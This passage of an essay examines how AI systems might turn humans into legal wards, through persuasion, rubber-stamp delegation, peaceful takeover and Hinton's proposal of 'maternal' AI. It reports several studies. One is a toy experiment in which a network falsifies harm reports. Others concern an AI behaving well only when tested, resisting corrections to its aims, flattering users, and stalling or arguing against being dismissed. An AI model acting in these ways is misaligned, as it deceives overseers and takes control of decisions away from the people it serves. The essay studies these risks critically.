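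A standard of competence tied to the ability of the best traders would disqualify more people every year. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the standard to what an ordinary adult can do and requiring anyone who deals with humans to offer a contract that such an adult can handle. The AIs would lose a little efficiency on each human lease. This route to wardship is the easiest to foresee, because people would notice when they could no longer rent a flat, and they would probably demand such a law.

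### A pharmacist and the persuaders

AIs might also make people wards to protect them from other AIs. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Hackenburg led an earlier set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, that helps to explain how AIs persuade people. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues, 707 in total. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

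Neither study shows that people cannot resist AIs. If a canvasser won over five people in a hundred, an AI three times as effective would win over fifteen, and the other eighty-five would remain unpersuaded. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also much easier than getting them to hand over their savings. The rest of this example therefore assumes a much stronger persuader than anyone has demonstrated.

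Suppose that, some decades from now, a healthy retired pharmacist owns $2 million in shares, which pay her $80,000 a year. An AI seller talks to her for three evenings about a stake in a data centre. It answers all her questions patiently, and she gives it $300,000 of her shares for a stake worth $120,000. The next year another seller does the same. If she keeps losing $180,000 a year, her $2 million will be gone in a little over eleven years. Millions of other people are losing money the same way.

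The legislature gives each of them an AI adviser that reviews large sales, but the sellers persuade people to ignore it. The legislature then lets the adviser delay a sale for a week, but the sellers come back every evening that week, so it lets the adviser refuse a sale. When the sellers persuade people to switch to advisers that the sellers run, the legislature requires a court's permission to change advisers, and by then the adviser is a guardian. Each change fixed a weakness in the one before, and the pharmacist may well have supported them all.

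She is also much richer than she would have been without it. If she made no more bad deals after the second, she still has $1.4 million of shares in her name, which pay her about $56,000 a year. The stock market has not fallen, and AI owners have seen nothing that threatens them. Assadi's argument has worked exactly as he hoped, but it has not protected her power to decide.

Then she decides to spend $200,000 on a campaign to repeal the law. Her guardian refuses because it suspects that a seller who would profit from repeal has talked her into it. The guardian may be right. She gives the court excellent reasons, but a good persuader would have supplied those, so they don't show that the decision is her own. She has the same problem as a recovered ward whose insistence that he is well is treated as a symptom. Her vote could be challenged in the same way. The Spanish judge took away M.'s vote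 partly because she was very easily influenced, and that reason applies to all voters if AIs can influence anyone.

Being persuaded is not a sign of incapacity. The people in the 2025 experiments changed their minds when someone gave them a lot of relevant information, which is what sensible people do. If the information was false, the fault lay with whoever supplied it. A law can therefore restrict sellers without limiting buyers' legal powers. American rules already give people three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes.

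A stronger rule could be modelled on contracts with children, which only the child can cancel. If the pharmacist had six months to cancel any contract that an AI had talked her into, she would have got her $300,000 of shares back as soon as she or her adviser worked out what the stake was worth. It would be a nuisance that some honest sellers would refuse to deal with her or would charge her more, but she would still manage her own affairs.

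The rule would not protect her from a seller who persuaded her every six months not to cancel, and nobody can cancel a vote after the count. If AIs were that persuasive, a country would have to limit what they may say to people, or who may run them. Such limits would be hard to enforce, but taking the vote away from every human would be far worse.

### Consent as a formality

People could also lose control of their affairs without any court finding them incapable. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company founder who uses three AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One does market research, one builds a prototype and one prepares a pitch to investors. He gives them instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. To finish their work, they may need to buy data, negotiate a patent licence or sue a supplier that fails to deliver.

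The law does not treat these agents as persons, so the founder still owns the business and his consent is still required. But suppose his agents bring him 300 contracts a day. Reading each for five minutes would take 25 hours, so he approves them all with one click. Gaius described a similar arrangement in Rome, where women ran their own affairs and their guardians approved as a formality. The founder's approval is a formality like the guardian's, even though the business is his own.

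*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why such habits might be hard to reverse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs did the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government could neglect its citizens without losing much labor or revenue. Economic power would also bring political influence, which could then be used to remove limits on the use of AI. All this could happen through companies and ministries each choosing the cheaper and better service, without any AI planning a takeover.

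Kolt expects AIs to write, interpret and enforce law as well as use it. They already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and researchers have tested their ability to write judicial opinions. If that work became routine, AIs would help decide when a human's consent counts and what a person must understand before giving it. Kolt hopes that humans and AIs will reshape the law together in a way that preserves or even strengthens human agency. That could happen only if people keep checking the AIs' work, and the founder has already stopped reading his contracts.

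Delegation differs from wardship, however, because the person who delegates can take the authority back. Rich people have long signed what their lawyers put in front of them without becoming wards. The founder can dismiss his agents tomorrow, a power the Florida widow did not have over her guardian. That power protects him as long as he can run his business without the agents or hire rivals who would act differently. It protects him much less if courts and customers expect answers within a second and every available agent gives the same advice.

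He could test how much control he still has by reading ten of the 300 contracts each day, chosen at random, and rejecting the ones he dislikes. If the agents then bring him better contracts, he is still in charge, but if they reach the same result through other contracts, his signature has become a formality.

This is probably the most likely of the three routes, because it needs no new law and saves somebody time at every step. It should also be the easiest to reverse legally, since the founder has kept all his rights, but after twenty years of clicking he may no longer know how to use them.

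### Would a peaceful loss be acceptable?

Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers and employs Assadi as its chief of staff. Barnett thinks an AI takeover could be acceptable if it were peaceful, with AIs gradually gaining most of the world's wealth and influence through lawful work and trade rather than violence. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest it. Both men work in a business that gains from faster AI progress, though this doesn't show that their views are wrong.

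There are good arguments for Barnett's view. Every generation hands the world to another whose values it cannot control, and if AIs have interests of their own, those should count for something. People also do not need to dominate the world to live well in it. If AIs made the economy a thousand times larger and humans received 1 per cent of it, humans would still be ten times richer than today.

But losing dominance is different from losing legal agency. The people of Luxembourg have almost no influence over world affairs, yet they can sell their houses, sue their banks and vote out their government. If humanity were in Luxembourg's position, it would have little to complain about. The pharmacist in the example is much worse off than a Luxembourger, even if she has more money.

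But the first loss could lead to the second. Luxembourg is safe partly because it has treaties and allies, and its neighbours find it useful. Humans who produced nothing and had no political influence would keep their legal powers only as long as the AIs chose to respect those powers. Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. A takeover could leave humans in this position even if it were entirely peaceful and lawful, much as L. T. Hill had a judge's approval for Martha Roberts's petrol bill.

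## Would an AI built to care for people leave them in charge of their lives?

Guive Assadi expects AIs to leave human property alone because taking it would make their own property less secure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks people will survive only if AIs care about them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI, so that systems much smarter than people would look after them as a mother looks after her baby. He was still arguing for this in Tenerife and Vienna in October 2026.

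Hinton thinks that companies' plans to keep AI submissive will fail, because a much smarter system will find ways around any restraint. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence but considers more powerful AI inevitable. He described the maternal proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

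Such an AI might keep people alive and still make them wards, since a devoted guardian can take over a person's decisions as completely as a greedy one. Hinton says both that a baby controls its mother and that nobody can fire their mother.

### How far a baby controls its mother

A baby controlling its mother is the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put great effort into this arrangement, and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. In Tenerife he said that the cry can determine what she does, although she is far more capable (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026).

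A baby's cry influences its mother, but she decides what it means and how to respond. The baby controls her only through her concern for its welfare, so it loses that control when it wants something she thinks would hurt it, such as the kitchen scissors. This is the best interests standard in its purest form. It would not help the Maine electrician stay in his own home if his guardian believed he would be safer elsewhere.

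Hinton's comparison would have allowed people more freedom if he had chosen an older child, since mothers let teenagers make plenty of bad choices. One of his slides in Toronto went beyond safety and said that AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Someone who never decides anything has not realised much potential, so an AI with this aim would have a reason to leave people some decisions, but it would also judge how limited their potential was.

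### A mother nobody can dismiss

"An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother," Hinton said, in a remark that Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* credits to Forbes. This is partly a prediction. If a superintelligent system can evade every restraint, people will be unable to dismiss it and will have to hope it is kind. But Hinton also offers it as a reason to prefer AI mothers to AI assistants, while a ward would have reason to worry about a carer who can't be dismissed.

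A court can remove a child from a mother who harms him, and her legal power over him ends when he turns 18. Hinton compares a caring AI to a mother and people to her babies, but these babies never grow up, so his comparison includes the mother's love without an age at which her power ends.

Hinton argues that "most" caring AIs would not want to delete their concern for people, even if they could rewrite their own code. He compares them to a mother who may long to sleep while her baby cries but would not choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He expects the AIs that keep their concern to protect people from those that don't.

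The answer is sound, but it applies equally to mistaken aims. Anyone who judges a change by their present aims will usually refuse one that defeats those aims. Suppose developers trained an AI to care about people's health and comfort but forgot about their right to make their own decisions. If somebody later tried to add respect for that right, the AI would have a reason to resist, because people who decide for themselves sometimes get hurt.

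### What the critics say

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his talk that he had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that "preserves human dignity and human agency", and said nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. She did not explain how people could keep their agency alongside a system able to outwit them, which was Hinton's original problem. But she identified that people in his picture have no say in their lives, even though they are safe and loved.

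Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AIs than try to instil human values in AIs. Collaboration would suit people better than being cared for like babies, provided they still had something to contribute.

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist, though perhaps not in intent, because it assumes that care is women's work and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to them. She prefers governance and accountability. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on hormones and brain chemistry that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. Boran adds that there is no guarantee simulated care would hold once incentives change.

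Wards can do without their guardian's feelings if the guardian behaves well, so Thagard's point about chemistry does not defeat Hinton's idea. The worry about changing incentives is more serious, although human love does not always survive them either. Boran also notes that scientists dispute whether maternal instinct exists. The journalist Chelsea Conaboy argued in *Mother Brain* (2022) that people, including fathers, become good carers largely by caring for a child. If she is right, Hinton should talk about training instead of instinct. That may help his case, since developers know how to train an AI.

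In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) reverse Hinton's analogy and make humans the parents. People would guide a developing AI firmly at first, then hand over decisions in steps, negotiating each one. The AI would gain the independence that the babies in Hinton's analogy never receive. Mossakowski and Grass accept that this is risky but think permanent control would probably end in rebellion. Once the AI has grown up, though, nothing obliges it to treat people in the same way. They hope that human creativity and unpredictability will give it a reason to keep granting people rights. Those rights would then depend on people continuing to interest the AI, much as Nora's comforts in Ibsen's play depended on her staying charming.

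### Thirsty people in a toy world

When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton said, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) later tested a version of it in a tiny simulated world. A few people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. A neural network can serve them within two time steps or earn rewards from a separate task. A second network, called the "mother", trains the first to score how acceptable each action is for the people affected, and is then removed. After that, a fixed rule blocks any action that scores below one half, unless every available action does.

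In the broadest trial, Balogh raised the reward for the network's own task from 2 to 60. With the rule, the network poisoned nobody in any of five runs, though in one run it kept missing requests it could have met. Without the rule, it was still poisoning people at the end of the first phase in three of the five runs, although it had learned to rate poisoning correctly. The trial as a whole failed the criteria Balogh had set in advance, and he now thinks two of them were badly chosen. In this small world, learning what was good for people was not enough to make the network safe, and it became safe because the rule blocked its bad choices. Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep such a rule, so Hinton's claim about self-modification remains untested.

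Another trial added an option, "hide", which falsified the report of what had happened to the thirsty person. A network that had learned from these reports chose it at almost every step. It caused about 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reports showed no harm at all. A network that used the person's actual condition instead caused only the unavoidable harm. Courts that rely on a guardian's own annual reports can likewise miss harm that the guardian conceals.

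Balogh's measure of harm counts poisoned water and missed requests, but not clean water brought to someone who did not ask for it. Nobody in the toy world can refuse a drink, so a network could get a perfect score for care without having to respect a decision.

### Care as building someone up

The psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how people care for children. On her account, a good carer helps the other person become able to act for themselves rather than aiming at a fixed result. Rousse (2026) applies this to AI in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. He begins with a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people who leave the work to machines may forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could lose the more basic ability to care about anything.

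He describes this ability as four skills that people keep only by practising them: noticing what matters to them, putting it into words, committing themselves without knowing how things will turn out, and coordinating with others by making and keeping promises. Suppose a man wants to write to a brother he has not spoken to for ten years. One AI writes a graceful letter in seconds. Another asks what he most wants his brother to know, and he spends an hour working out his answer. Rousse would call the first AI's help enfeebling, even if it produced the better letter.

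He turns the skills into questions for evaluating a system, such as whether it helps users express a concern themselves or does it for them. He reports no test, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the letter-writing AI to 200 volunteers and the questioning AI to another 200 for six months, then ask all of them to settle a disagreement with a friend without help.

An AI built on Rousse's account would make a much better guardian than one built on Hinton's, but the account suits a growing child better than a widow who is losing her abilities. It also leaves the carer to judge what will build someone up. Brian Christian, a writer on AI whom Rousse draws on, stresses that carers often go against what a person wants now for that person's own good. That is true of parents, but L. T. Hill could have said the same about Martha Roberts. Rousse adds that ethical care must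 respect autonomy and avoid domination, but he does not explain who would enforce this.

### Care as keeping sheep

In Tenerife, Hinton remarked that people give chickens no rights because they think themselves cleverer than chickens. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) base a test on the same comparison in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. Humans love some animals and eat others, and usually have a justification for it. The "Shepherd Test" tests whether an AI treats weaker agents this way, by nurturing them, controlling them, using them for its own ends and giving moral reasons for what it does.

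The formal version scores an AI from 0 to 1 on using others, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit, and preserving itself. It does not score moral reasoning. To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, and exceed a mid-range threshold for care. If the high thresholds were 0.8 and the care threshold 0.4, an AI with 0.9 for use, control and self-preservation and 0.5 for care would pass, while one with 0.9 for care and 0.1 for control would fail.

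Passing the test is therefore a warning sign, because it shows that an AI behaves like a dominant species. But Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passes would avoid "domesticating" humans, and they suggest "Shepherd-compliant certification". These ideas don't fit their formula, because under it an AI that refused to control anyone could not be certified.

The paper proposes running the test in simulations and describes one in which a household robot is in charge of a cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and an artificial pet. The household robot earns rewards only for running the house well, so observers can see whether it helps the pet reach its charger or shuts the pet out. The paper includes no experiment and does not explain how to calculate the scores. To be useful to potential wards, the test would also need a score for how many decisions the weaker agents still make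 after a year with the robot.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should "generally err on the side of their autonomy". The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can simply provide working code to someone who doesn't want a coding lesson. This is a better rule than always making people do the work themselves, though Claude has to guess what they would endorse.

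OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own. Under the version tested in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a model that notices someone in immediate danger should try to prevent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution".

Companies can write such rules more easily than they can make models follow them. Ahmed and colleagues had AI models write test questions for each rule, then had each company's own models judge the answers its models gave. Anthropic's models followed their company's rules about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. These models are now old, and the companies have since changed their rules. Some of the failures were also doubtful. The judges marked models down for explaining how to give CPR because the rule on immediate danger called for only general advice,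 although most people facing such an emergency would want the specific instructions.

### When ChatGPT guesses your age

OpenAI's rules about freedom are mainly for adults. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of other goals, so a user's freedom now depends on whether the company thinks they are an adult. People can lie about their birthday, so in January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18.

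The system uses the age the user has given, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and their pattern of ChatGPT use over time. If the user's age remains uncertain, it applies the restrictions for minors, which limit content such as sexual role play and graphic violence. An adult who is wrongly restricted can regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

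This is an automated status test. The law also restricts people by age, but it uses their date of birth. ChatGPT estimates age from behaviour that tends to go with being young, so it may mistake an adult for a teenager if they chat like one.

OpenAI did not publish error rates when it launched the system, but a hypothetical example shows the effect of its default. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system restricts 90 of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults (45 people), a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. If OpenAI makes the system more cautious, so that it restricts 95 minors and 10 per cent of adults, almost half of the restricted accounts belong to adults.

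Courts are supposed to do the opposite when in doubt. A judge in Maine who is unsure whether the electrician can manage must let him keep his rights. OpenAI's default is reasonable for a chatbot, since the restrictions are mild and an adult can lift them in a few minutes, though he has to submit a picture of his face to correct the company's mistake. A bank or a voting office that copied this default would treat adults as incapable until they proved otherwise.

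### Measuring help and harm

Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench (2025) to test whether AI assistants support their users' agency. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, keeping social boundaries and not trying to change the user's values. AI models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies.

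The assistants gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall. Anthropic's did best on average but worst at leaving users' values alone. More capable models were not consistently better, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as AI improves. The scores depend on the researchers' idea of agency, which can count a tutorial as support even when an accountant wanted only a formula. The test used invented messages, so it cannot show what happens to real people who use an assistant for months.

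In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud used automated classifiers to check 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, replace their values with its own judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a serious risk of distorting beliefs, one in 2,100 values, and one in 6,000 actions. But if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 77,000.

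The risk was higher when people discussed relationships and how to live. Some users had Claude write whole messages to a partner and apparently sent them word for word, much like the man with the letter. Claude agreed with others that people were persecuting them.

The study measured risk, not harm, because the researchers saw only the conversations and not what people did afterwards. They also could not know whether a user would have made the same choice alone. Signs of risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because the users and their topics may have changed as well as the models.

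The study's most worrying result is that users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. People like being agreed with, so companies that train their models on users' approval may train them to weaken users' judgement. Ahmed and colleagues recount a similar, earlier case from April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users more, against the company's own rules. OpenAI later blamed how it had weighted feedback.

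### From advice to power

In these studies, a user who disliked what the assistant said could ignore it or close the window. A guardian can overrule a ward's refusal, and the studies did not measure what an AI does when it has that power. The results are useful as warnings, because a system that nudges people's values in conversation is a poor candidate for controlling their money. Good results would prove much less, since an AI that advises tactfully may still be overbearing when given a guardian's power.

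Good test results may also be unreliable, because an AI that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. Hinton warned of this in Tenerife, calling it the "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

Researchers could still test for overruling directly and cheaply. They could have an AI manage $500 for each of several hundred volunteers, with instructions to protect the money, without telling it that this was an experiment. Some volunteers would show that they understood the odds of a lottery, then tell the AI to spend $200 on tickets. Others would tell it to transfer the account to a rival assistant. A good adviser would object once and then do as it was told. If the AI stalled, or patiently talked people out of dismissing it, it would be treating them as Hinton's babies, even if it seemed to care about them.
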